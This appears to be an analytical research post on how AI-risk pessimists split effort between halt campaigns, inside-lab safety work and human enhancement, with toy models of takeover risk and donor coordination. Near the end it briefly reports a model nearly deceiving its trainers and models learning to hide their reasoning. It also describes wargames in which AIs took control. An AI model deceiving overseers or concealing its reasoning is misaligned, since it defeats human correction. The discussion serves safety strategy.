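CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for money in May 2025, when the group had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. The year before, several donors had each given six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Then its income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and others turned it down. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had better options or no longer thought politics was effective, and others had heard from third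 parties that CAIP was a poor use of money.

Green-Lowe thought CAIP had done well for a group that averaged about six full-time staff. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP's supporters conclude that funders expected more certainty from advocates than from researchers. In their view, CAIP was building relationships for a time when a crisis would make Congress want to act, and funders closed it before that happened.

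*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* also gives an account less flattering to CAIP, which hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. It lacked technical expertise, its staff disagreed about direction, and two of its founders left early. Several people who knew the funders told the writer that these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy, and the writer came to give the problems more weight. Even the writer, a sympathetic insider, says nobody really knows what CAIP achieved.

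One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal pointed out that a funder who had heard damaging things in confidence could reasonably decline without repeating them, so the funders' silence fits either account. MIRI wanted much stronger measures than CAIP did, so its refusal counts a little against the idea that CAIP was simply too bold for its funders. But MIRI isn't mainly a grant-maker and had its own staff to pay. The case is also a poor test of how funders treat halt advocacy, because CAIP never asked for a halt.

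### What critics suspect

Many critics suspect that funders go easy on AI companies because of their ties to them. Moskovitz and Tallinn did both invest in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. The leader of PauseAI US has accused Open Philanthropy of turning down a pause campaign in 2023 to serve Anthropic's interests, but offered no evidence of that motive.

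The simplest version of the theory that funders avoid halt advocacy to protect their AI investments now looks weak. Moskovitz has given $10 million to the best-known advocate of shutting the industry down, and Tallinn funds both MIRI and PauseAI. The financial incentive is also smaller than it seems. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of AI shares that would lose half their value in a halt, and a $10 million gift would raise the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points. The gift would then cause an expected loss of $500,000 on the shares, a twentieth of the gift's size.

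A commenter on the former CAIP employee's essay argued that greed need not be involved, because founders who like and trust people at AI companies may hire grant-makers who sincerely share their outlook. This is harder to dismiss than an explanation based on greed, but the evidence for it is mostly that it sounds plausible. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI doesn't refute it, because one person can give money away without changing how a large institution makes decisions. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organization brought in an almost entirely new leadership team that year, which makes old friendships a less convincing explanation of its present grants.

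The claim that funders prefer research has better evidence. The former CAIP employee reports that the major funders employ about four academic researchers for every expert in advocacy, and counts more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers but none that leads directly into advocacy. CAIP's director also looked up the AI grant-makers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. Both writers had an obvious grievance, but much of their evidence can be checked against public profiles. It shows what grant-makers know best, but not that a panel with more lobbyists would have saved CAIP.

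The director wanted funders to publish their criteria for scoring applications, as some American homelessness programmes do. An applicant there might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Publishing them would at least show applicants what a funder valued. But nobody can count the catastrophes an AI policy group has prevented, and awarding points for meetings would give lobbyists a reason to hold unproductive ones.

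The reputational explanation has the least evidence. Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* then suspected that the foundation wanted to protect its influence, and wondered whether intelligence enhancement was one of the disputed subjects. Others have suggested that hostile press coverage frightened CAIP's donors. These are guesses about private motives, but either could be true, since enhancement attracts accusations of eugenics and a foundation that works with governments has a reputation to protect.

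### Giving without the large funders

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the research on protest, couldn't find a grant-maker he trusted enough to follow, so he chose his own donations. In 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and wrote that no plan for avoiding one looked feasible. He supports halt advocacy as the least bad plan but admits he has no strong argument for ranking it first.

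PauseAI US was his favourite among the groups whose donors get a tax deduction. He valued its letter-writing campaigns, which he thought might matter more than its protests. ControlAI was his tentative favourite among the groups without that deduction, but most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund that cannot support it.

A year earlier, Dickens had been 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had poor judgment on AI policy, and he treated its support for a policy group as a mild reason to donate elsewhere. He thought it avoided groups that put extinction first or opposed AI companies. One of its grant investigators pointed out that Open Philanthropy had just recommended money for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities and was among Dickens's own top five. Dickens had also written that MIRI didn't aim its work at policymakers, and MIRI's chief executive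 corrected him.

That mistake is typical of what can go wrong for small donors. Lobbying groups keep much of their work private to avoid embarrassing the officials they advise, so outsiders see mainly what the groups choose to publish. Dickens partly deals with this by preferring groups that state their aims openly, but he can't tell from those statements how effective a group is. One critic of his choices thought donations to PauseAI US did net harm, and accused the group of misleading people about the purpose of a protest at OpenAI. Dickens read the exchange and found it troubling but less serious than the critic did.

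### Funders who think enhancement will come too late

Benson-Tilsen says that several funders have told him they won't pay for germline engineering because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He doesn't name them, and some may have been giving a polite excuse for avoiding a controversial subject.

He suspects that the funders' reason makes sense only if they mean something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and he points out that the decision should then depend on whether the figure is 90% or 40%. If the yearly risk is constant, bringing the rescue forward from year 35 to year 25 would add about 4 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival at the 90% estimate, and about 12 at 40%. Even at 90%, there is good reason to pay for the work if money could really bring the rescue forward by ten years. The funders' objection is convincing only if timelines are much shorter.

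Some funders may now expect transformative AI soon. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grants writes that it may arrive within a few years, but adds that most of the organization's work is worth doing even if it takes much longer. Most of its AI teams also hedge across different arrival dates. A funder that hedges this way can't reject enhancement just because it thinks AGI will probably come first.

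### Money from the AI companies

Coefficient Giving is preparing for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. AI company staff, many of whom own very valuable shares, are an obvious possible source. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, but it doesn't say in its letter how much of that came from people at AI companies.

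The clearest examples so far are political donations. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million, a quarter of what the group had raised by June, and Axios reported that the company had given nothing more since. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, the PAC that opposes regulation. AI wealth is already funding both sides of the argument about regulation, but neither donation funded advocacy for a halt.

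AI company staff might give differently from their employers. Some are frightened enough to say so in public, and donors who know the companies from inside may trust the companies' promises less. But staff also know safety researchers personally, and a halt would reduce the value of the shares they hoped to give away. If they mostly fund technical research, the funding gap between that research and halt advocacy will widen. But the halt groups are so small that even 1% of a billion dollars would more than double MIRI's budget for a year.

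## At what estimates the ranking of the routes changes

Two people who agree that the present course will probably end in disaster can still rank the routes in opposite orders. A small model helps show which of their estimates causes this. It compares routes only by how much each lowers the chance that AI takes control.

A campaign for an agreement helps by changing which future happens. Let c be the amount by which it raises the chance of an agreement, and suppose this probability comes from Plan D, the race in which only a few staff in each company work on the danger. Let r₀ be the risk of takeover under Plan D and r₁ the risk under the agreement. The campaign then lowers the overall risk by

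c × (r₀ − r₁).

Inside-lab work mostly makes one future safer. Let d be the probability of Plan D and i the amount by which the work lowers the risk if Plan D happens. The gain is

d × i.

The gains from campaigning and inside-lab work are equal when i = c × (r₀ − r₁) / d. The model overstates the value of campaigning by assuming that a failed campaign does no harm, and understates that of inside-lab work by assuming it helps only under Plan D.

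### Greenblatt's figures

In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, the verified slowdown. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points (0.01 × 38). According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt later gave Plan D a 28% chance. Insiders would then match a campaign that achieved this shift by lowering the risk within Plan D by 1.4 points (0.38 / 0.28), from 45% to 43.6%.

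His revised estimate of the risk under Plan A is about 19%, so raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point now lowers the overall risk by 0.26 points. Insiders would match that by cutting the risk they work on by only 0.9 points. If ten careful employees at the leading company could cut that risk from 45% to 40%, they would lower the overall risk by 1.4 points, as much as a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by more than five percentage points.

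The value of an agreement also depends on what would have happened without it. Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20% under Plan C, in which the leading company briefly pauses. An agreement that replaced Plan C would barely lower the risk, while persuading a company to switch from Plan D to Plan C would lower it by 25 points, almost as much as replacing Plan D with a treaty would. The figures for Plans A and C aren't strictly comparable, but by his estimates a campaign helps most where the companies would otherwise have been reckless.

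### A stronger pessimist's figures

A pessimist might put the risk at 95% under Plan D and at 60% even after a halt. These figures are invented, but a follower of MIRI might give roughly the same ones. For this pessimist, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to a halt lowers the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points, nearly as much as on Greenblatt's original figures and more than on his revised ones. The table also includes Kokotajlo's estimates and uses Greenblatt's 28% as the pessimist's chance of Plan D.

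| Whose figures | Risk under Plan D | Risk under an agreement or halt | Gain from moving one percentage point | Chance of Plan D | Fall in Plan D risk that would match it | Same fall as a rise in the odds of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original | 45% | 7% | 0.38 points | 28% | 1.4 points | 6% |
| Greenblatt, revised | 45% | 19% | 0.26 points | 28% | 0.9 points | 4% |
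| Kokotajlo | 90% | 15% | 0.75 points | 20% | 3.8 points | 43% |
| Stronger pessimist (invented) | 95% | 60% | 0.35 points | 28% | 1.3 points | 27% |

On the stronger pessimist's estimates, insiders would have to improve the odds of avoiding a takeover by 27%, compared with 4% on Greenblatt's revised figures. In both cases, takeover risk would have to fall by about one percentage point, but the stronger pessimist starts with only a 5% chance of avoiding a takeover, which insiders would have to raise to 6.25%.

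If work improves the odds by the same proportion in both cases, it lowers the risk about five times as much from Greenblatt's starting estimate as from the pessimist's. The gap is probably wider, because someone who thinks alignment needs decades would expect a few months of careful work to achieve almost nothing, so i would be close to zero.

The disagreement depends more on what insiders can achieve than on the odds of a treaty. The table's estimates of how much an agreement would reduce risk differ by at most a factor of three, and the pessimist's estimate lies between Greenblatt's two. Estimates of what insiders add range from nothing to enough to be worth a career.

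The chance of a treaty still matters because it affects c. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. If a campaign raises the odds of a deal by a given small proportion, it adds about 3.4 times as many percentage points to a 20% chance as to a 5% chance. But MIRI chose campaigning even though it expected its campaign to fail, so a high chance of a treaty can't explain its choice.

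### The effects nobody has measured

Nobody has measured c or i. Studies of protests measure votes, and tests of safety methods record how models behave, but neither shows how much the chance of a treaty or a takeover changed. Estimates of the risk after a halt are also little better than guesses. As Larsen pointed out in *Plan A* (2026), nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in nearly as much depth, so they are more likely to have hidden difficulties.

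Suppose, for illustration, that the same people and money could either improve the odds of avoiding takeover under Plan D by 1% or fund a campaign that raises the chance of an agreement by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how much each option would reduce overall risk, in chances per million, and includes results for a campaign ten times more or less effective.

| Use of the same effort | Greenblatt's revised figures | Kokotajlo's figures | Stronger pessimist's figures |
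|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-lab work | 690 | 180 | 130 |
| Campaign that adds 0.01 percentage points | 26 | 75 | 35 |
| Campaign that adds 0.1 percentage points | 260 | 750 | 350 |
| Campaign that adds 1 percentage point | 2,600 | 7,500 | 3,500 |

With the middle estimate of the campaign's effect, Greenblatt's figures favour inside-lab work by nearly three to one. The campaign is favoured by about four to one on Kokotajlo's figures and by nearly three to one on the pessimist's. All three agree about how the effort would change the odds in each case. They differ only about the risks and the chance of Plan D, but those differences are large enough that they should not all take the same job.

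But if the campaign is ten times more effective than assumed, all three should campaign, and if it is ten times less effective, all three should work inside a company. The ranking changes in the same way if work inside a company is ten times more or less effective than assumed.

Errors of this size are easy to make. ControlAI guesses that $50 million a year would give it a 10% chance of securing a ban on superintelligence. On the stronger pessimist's figures, that would reduce overall risk by 3.5 percentage points. Insiders with the same money could match this only by cutting the risk under Plan D from 95% to 82.5%. If ControlAI is ten times too optimistic, insiders would only need to cut that risk to 93.75%. The stronger pessimist would probably still back ControlAI, but someone with Greenblatt's view of what insiders can do might not.

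The pessimist's preference also depends on how much a halt would help. With the middle estimate, campaigning for a halt beats working inside a lab only if the risk after a halt is below about 82%. Someone who thinks a halt would only postpone the disaster has little reason to campaign for one, unless they value the extra years for their own sake or expect somebody to use them well.

### Adding enhancement

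Enhancement depends on two more conditions. Humanity must get enough time, and the enhanced people must be ready before it runs out. Let t be the probability of getting the decades this needs, whether through a long halt or because AI advances slowly. Let e be the amount by which the work raises the chance that enhanced people are ready within that time. If r₁ is the risk after such a wait without them and r₂ the risk with them, the gain is

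t × e × (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose the stronger pessimist thinks enhanced researchers would cut the risk after a long wait from 60% to 30%. The next table shows how much readiness the same effort would have to add for enhancement to match the other two routes, using the middle estimate of the campaign's effect.

| Chance of a long enough wait (t) | Gain per percentage point of readiness, in chances per million | Readiness needed to match inside-lab work | Readiness needed to match the campaign |
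|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 4.4 points | 12 points |
| 5% | 150 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 600 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

A project that brought enhancement forward by ten years could add well over 12 points. If the wait was equally likely to end at any time between its 20th and 60th year, having enhanced people ready in year 35 rather than year 45 would add 25 points. But Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong method would cost $200 million to $1 billion to develop, so the project should be compared with a campaign that has a similar budget.

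A long halt is also worth more if enhancement is ready in time. For this pessimist, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to a long halt is worth 0.35 points without enhanced people and 0.65 with them. Enhancement adds nothing to the value of a halt that ends after ten years, because the enhanced children would still be at school.

Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that anyone can hold AI back for much longer than a few decades. Training keeps getting cheaper, and the risk of other disasters that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, adds up during the wait. A few decades is long enough for one generation of enhanced children, but not if there are many delays.

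Capable AI might shorten the wait. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes a very low-confidence guess that researchers could copy human brains into software within three to five years of having fairly powerful AIs. The project might need trillions of dollars and government help. The same passage calls the project very hard under Plan B, in which the United States tries to hold China back, and almost hopeless under Plan C. Under Plan A there might be time, so t would be closer to the chance of a ten-year deal than of a forty-year one. MIRI's halt would rule out this shortcut because it would stop anyone from building the AIs it depends on.

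People also disagree about how much enhancement would lower the risk. A scenario co-author at the AI Futures Project told a reader that enhancement was only one of several ways the world might become better prepared. Public debate could improve, for instance, or companies might have to prove that their systems were safe. The reader replied that these alternatives looked much weaker. If enhancement cut the risk by 5 points instead of 30, every readiness figure in the table would be six times larger.

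### How the model fits four actual choices

**Greenblatt** has published his estimates of the risk under each plan and his conclusion that most effort should go into Plans C and D, but how much he thinks a given effort would achieve on each route has to be inferred. On his revised figures, his conclusion makes sense if the effort that improves the odds under Plan D by 1% would add less than about 0.27 percentage points to the chance of an agreement. He also co-wrote a scenario that recommends an agreement. That is consistent with his conclusion, because a treaty can be the best thing for governments to do even if one more researcher would achieve little by asking for it.

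**Kokotajlo** has published most of the risks and probabilities needed for the model, and they give him the strongest reason in the first table to seek an agreement. His 15% for Plan A covers every kind of catastrophe. If the risk of takeover were 30%, the highest figure any of his co-authors gave, each percentage point added to the chance of an agreement would still be worth 0.6 points. This helps explain why he promotes a deal with China that he considers unlikely. He has not published an estimate of how much his own work raises the chance of a deal.

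His risk estimates apply to a well-designed deal that comes in time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes about 100 exercises in which people played governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had agreed in principle to something like Plan A before play began, and these went much better on average. But roughly twice, the players only restricted computing power, made little progress on alignment for several years, and lost control after a new government lifted the limits. In many of the other games, leaders agreed to a shutdown only after a frightening incident, usually too late. Because the results depend on what the players believed, they are more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for estimating its chance of success. They suggest that a campaign that wins a late or crude agreement would gain much less than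 75 points.

Kokotajlo says he would change his plan to something much closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that deals could last for decades. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to take over the world, he would want something faster.

**MIRI** has published fewer estimates that can be used in a formula. It says extinction is the expected outcome with present methods and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. This implies a high r₀ and a much lower r₁, but the 95% and 60% used here are not MIRI's numbers. With figures close to these, MIRI could be quite wrong about its chances of persuading governments and still be right not to send its staff to the companies. Its choice would be harder to defend if a halt left the risk almost unchanged, an objection Yudkowsky and Soares answer partly by pointing to human enhancement.

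Benson-Tilsen has published arguments against confidence in short timelines, and one of his examples uses a hazard of 5% a year. At that rate, there is about a 21% chance that AGI will not arrive within 30 years even without a halt, which puts him near the bottom row of the enhancement table. He also implies that enhanced people would greatly reduce the risk and that one more worker would help a very small field a lot, but the size of both effects is inferred. Someone who shared his hopes for enhancement but expected AGI within three years would have to get nearly all of t from a halt. They should probably campaign for the halt first, unless their money or skills would accomplish much more in a biology laboratory.

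## How people with different estimates can divide the work

Someone who shares Greenblatt's estimates has reason to work inside an AI company, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's has reason to campaign for an agreement. If people act on their own estimates, they will divide the work without anyone planning it. But they may divide it badly, because each person chooses without looking at what others are doing.

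### Why the best route should not get everything

Even people who agree on the best route should usually put some effort into the others, because the first people and dollars on a route tend to achieve the most. Karnofsky (2016) used this argument in *Worldview Diversification* to explain why Open Philanthropy funded causes as different as farm animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. He guessed that once a funder was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on such a cause, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

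Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Giving each option one share achieves 14 units of good, five from the best option and nine from the rest. Putting all ten shares into the best option only doubles its five units to 10. The best option should still get more than an equal share. If Karnofsky's guess held at every scale, the ideal split would give it ten times as much as each of the others, a little over half of the total, and achieve nearly 16 units.

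Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading money across several routes. If returns never diminished, someone who cared only about survival should put every dollar into the route with the highest expected effect, however uncertain the estimate. Karnofsky accepts this, and points out that a donor who achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt, as an investor might. But uncertainty makes it harder to believe that one route is far better than the rest. When a tenfold error could reverse the ranking, diminishing returns will often matter more than the estimated difference. A funder that already has staff in several fields can also expand its work in the right one quickly when the evidence changes.

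Karnofsky thinks the argument for splitting money between causes fails for anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better, and for individual donors, even one giving $100,000 a year. A small donor can't use up the good funding opportunities in any one route, so each donor can reasonably pick a single route as long as they don't all pick the same one.

People also have different skills. Suppose an expert achieves five times as much as an amateur. A machine-learning engineer wants a halt, and a former congressional aide thinks safety research is more promising. If each works on the route they favour, both work as amateurs. They would each see five times as much done on that route if the engineer did safety research and the aide advocated for a halt.

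### The 3rd person and the 3,000th

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* compares the 3,000th person in AI safety with the 300th in AI regulation and the 3rd in enhancement. A simple model supports this comparison. If every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already there. If a doubling is also equally valuable in each field, the 3rd person in enhancement adds about 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th in AI safety and 100 times as much as the 300th in AI regulation.

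That proviso fails for someone certain that AGI will arrive within five years, because germline engineering would then come too late to have any value, and multiplying zero by 1,000 still gives zero.

The count also depends on how you define each field. The *FAQ* notes that statistical genetics, reproductive science and stem cell biology advance without any help from people worried about AI, and treats this as a reason to expect success. The scientists doing that work therefore belong in the count. If 1,000 of them already work on the steps that germline engineering needs, a newcomer's advantage over the 3,000th AI safety researcher falls from a factor of about 1,000 to about 3. AI safety also has small subfields, and most people can be the third person to work on something if they define it narrowly enough.

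Finally, a field can be too small for diminishing returns to have begun. A third enthusiast without a laboratory may achieve very little. Benson-Tilsen answers that the subject's bad reputation has kept people away, so there are still easy ways to build the field. That may be right, and it suggests that asking what a newcomer would do in the first year is a better test than counting the people already in the field.

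### When everyone's second choice gets nothing

A route can get no money even if nobody thinks badly of it. Suppose campaigners and insiders each have $20 million. The campaigners think the first $10 million spent on a route would prevent a takeover in 10 cases out of 10,000 if it went to halt advocacy, 6 if it went to enhancement, and 1 if it went to inside-lab work. The insiders' estimates are 1 for halt advocacy, 6 for enhancement, and 10 for inside-lab work. On every route, the next $10 million achieves 80% as much as the first.

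| What the groups do | Halt advocacy | Inside-lab work | Enhancement | Benefit by the campaigners' estimates | Benefit by the insiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each funds only its favourite | $20m | $20m | Nothing | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Each moves $10m to enhancement | $10m | $10m | $20m | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Only the campaigners move $10m | $10m | $20m | $10m | 17.8 | 25.0 |

Both groups prefer the joint allocation to the one they would reach separately. But neither will be the first to put its second $10 million into enhancement, because that money achieves 8 on its favourite route and only 6 on enhancement. Each would also like the other to pay the whole cost of enhancement, so they need an agreement that both can trust.

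Such an agreement is useful only if both groups rate the first $10 million for enhancement between about 4.9 and 8. Without an agreement, enhancement would get nothing in that range because it is everyone's second choice, although everyone would be better off funding it. If both groups rated it above 8, either would fund it without being asked. If they rated it below about 4.9, they would lose more by giving up part of their favourite than they gained.

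Real pessimists may not agree on a second choice. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to follow a halt, but someone inside an AI company who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 probably ranks enhancement last. The two sides might more easily agree on ways to track chips and verify their use, since a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would need these as much as a treaty would.

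Sometimes donors only need to know what others are giving in order to coordinate. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) describes one donor who splits $900 equally among charities A, B and C, and another who splits $100 equally between C and D. C ends up with $350 and D with $50. If the second donor had seen from a public list of planned grants that C was already getting $300, they would probably have given the whole $100 to D.

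### Swaps, pooled estimates and reserved money

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with conflicting moral views can make bargains that each side considers an improvement. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control group. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam. The swap can make sense even if each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two opposing gifts as much as a single $500 gift to their own side, so each prefers giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

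Pessimists mostly disagree about facts rather than values, but Ord notes that different beliefs can also give people a reason to trade, as on the stock market. One donor might pay for a campaign urging safety researchers to leave AI companies while another pays to train researchers who will join those companies. They could both fund work on verification instead.

Each person in a swap has to trust the other to keep the bargain, which receipts or money held by a third party can help with. Each also has to trust that the other wasn't going to do the same thing anyway, which is much harder to check. *Counterfactual Trust* argues that this second kind of trust matters less between donors with similar values, because any money the swap frees will go somewhere both approve of. Pessimists share a goal, but some consider one another's favourite projects useless, so they can't count on approving of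 where the freed money goes.

Ord thinks such trust is easiest between people who know each other and over a short period, such as a year. A yearly donation swap therefore looks practical in a field this small, but an exchange of careers does not. Side payments could make career trades easier. An engineer who wanted a halt could join a company's safety team, and in return a donor who valued that work could pay the salary of a lobbyist for a halt, one year at a time, for as long as the engineer stayed.

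Larger groups could use a formula. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) propose in *Funding Public Projects* that donors put their money in a common pot and report how much they value each project. A computer then finds the division that maximizes the product of the donors' benefits, giving bigger contributors more weight. None of a donor's money goes to a project that donor considers worthless, and no other division would be better for everyone. But donors can gain by pretending to care less about a popular project, so that others pay for it. No rule that always finds an efficient division can prevent such lying unless it lets one person decide everything.

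The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses a system broadly like this. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that a dozen advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and that Jaan Tallinn, the funder, decided how far to trust each adviser. The system also calculated what an imaginary adviser with everyone's average estimates would fund. The system deliberately favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. MIRI's entire recommendation in that round, $54,000, came from a panel of three, while the main panel of six and the imaginary average adviser recommended nothing for it.

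Averaging people's estimates is a sensible way to form beliefs, but funding decisions based on the average can exclude every long shot. Funders can also prevent this by reserving money for a neglected route. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund is holding a separate round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", though that theme could cover much besides making people smarter.

Karnofsky offers an ethical argument for large funders to do something similar. He imagines people with different views negotiating before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that whoever gets most of the money should also support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On his estimate, a funder that gave nine tenths of its budget to other causes would still achieve half of what it could have achieved for its own. This is a good reason for a funder as large as Coefficient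 Giving to put some money into any route it finds plausible, but it is no reason to support a campaign the funder expects to do harm.

### When one route damages another

Dividing the work is less effective if the routes interfere with one another. Safety researchers may make an AI company look responsible, so that politicians see less need for a halt. How much this matters depends on the same estimates people disagree about. For example, on Greenblatt's revised figures, inside-lab work that improves the odds of avoiding takeover under Plan D by 1% would do net harm only if it also lowered the chance of an agreement by more than about 0.27 percentage points. On the stronger pessimist's invented figures, the threshold is about 0.04 points.

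Campaigners can also do damage if they attack everyone who works at an AI company, because managers may then start to see their own worried employees as the enemy. On Greenblatt's figures, a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about 38% as much as the inside-lab work, so it would do net harm if it destroyed more than 38% of that work's value. The stronger pessimist would consider the same campaign worthwhile even if it made the insiders' work useless.

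Judging by its own estimates, each side has little reason to worry about harming the other but good reason to resent being harmed. The two sides could bargain over this harm as well as over money. Campaigners could agree to criticise companies rather than individual researchers, and insiders could agree to say publicly that they want governments to stop everyone, including their employer.

The usual reply to worries that groups will interfere with each other's work is that a mature political movement needs both polite insiders and blunt outsiders. For example, a think tank that fears losing its access to diplomats can invite independent researchers to its events and let them describe the danger of extinction. Groups can also agree on one demand while disagreeing about the rest, as hundreds of organisations did in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. This reply seems right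 when groups differ in style. It is weaker when they disagree about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies at all, because people who think nobody should do that work won't be satisfied with any division of roles that includes it.

### When one group's gamble affects everyone

People can't divide up some decisions, because anyone who acts alone decides for everyone else. One violent protest could discredit every campaign for a halt, and one scientist was enough to produce the first gene-edited babies.

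Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why actions that any member of a group can take alone happen too often, even when everyone means well. Each person estimates whether the action would do good, and each estimate contains some error. Because anyone can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

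In their model, the errors follow a bell curve. If the action would do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, the chance that somebody takes it rises quickly with the number of people who could:

| People or groups able to act alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The reverse happens when anyone can block an action. A joint letter that needs every signature will contain only what the most cautious signatory accepts.

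Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people share their information first. If they still disagree, they can hold a vote, or each can ask whether most of the others would approve. People who can't communicate should demand a larger expected benefit before acting, and an even larger one if many others could act. American microbiologists set a precedent for restraint in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

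*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people already conform too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment. It argues that many people who defied the majority did great good, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have made history worse. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. A reader of the reply suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise.

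It also matters whose votes count, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Ellsberg's colleagues had their own reasons to keep the papers secret. Likewise, an employee who discovers a danger at an AI company shouldn't treat the silence of colleagues who own shares in it as evidence that speaking out would do harm. Pessimists who share a goal don't need a vote before holding an ordinary march, but they should consult each other before doing anything that affects all of them and is hard to undo, such as backing a flawed law that Congress might never repeal.

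### Agreeing in advance when to switch

People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. One critic of OpenAI thought its safety staff should leave and speak out if managers told them to improve scores on alignment tests while ignoring signs of real misalignment, or if they learned of a cover-up. Someone objected that the company might not tell staff enough for them to recognize these situations. The critic answered that failing to tell alignment researchers about a serious incident immediately would itself be a reason to speak out. Another participant proposed that safety researchers who had left consider returning to a company that did everything it could to bring about a treaty.

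Tripwires like these have a poor record. Researchers had agreed that a model deceiving its trainers would justify a shutdown, but they disagreed once Anthropic reported something close to that. Researchers also warn companies not to train models to make their written reasoning look good, because the models might learn to hide what they are doing. Anthropic has trained models this way by accident more than once, and that didn't lead to a shutdown either.

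One reason is that people describe the event too loosely and don't say who will judge whether it has happened. Those who would have to change course also have a motive to decide that it hasn't, since they could lose a salary or a reputation. A more basic problem is that both sides may have expected the event. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that MIRI's view of the danger is right. An incident that was 90% likely if MIRI is right and 70% likely if it is wrong should raise their confidence only to 24%. An incident that was 60% likely if MIRI is right and 10% likely if it is wrong should raise it to 60%. The Hugging Face incident moved so few people between camps partly because it was closer to the first case.

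A useful tripwire is therefore something that one side expects and the other doesn't, and that outsiders can check. These commitments are invented, but they have that form:

| Event | Who would switch | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model that failed its own published safety tests | Its safety staff | Resign and campaign for a halt |
| The United States and China cap training runs and allow inspections | Campaigners with scientific training | Work on alignment or enhancement |
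| No major government has limited training runs by the end of 2028 | Some donors to halt advocacy | Fund measures that companies could adopt themselves |

Publishing such a commitment takes little effort and makes a later change of mind harder to hide. It can also help employees act together, since someone who would achieve nothing by resigning alone could promise to leave if 200 colleagues did the same.

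A tripwire has to leave people enough time to switch to other work. A researcher might need a year to become useful to a campaign, so an event that occurs only when AI is nearly out of control would come too late. If AI could replace the companies' human researchers during 2027, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect, a tripwire set for the end of 2028 might be useful only to people who expect this to happen later.
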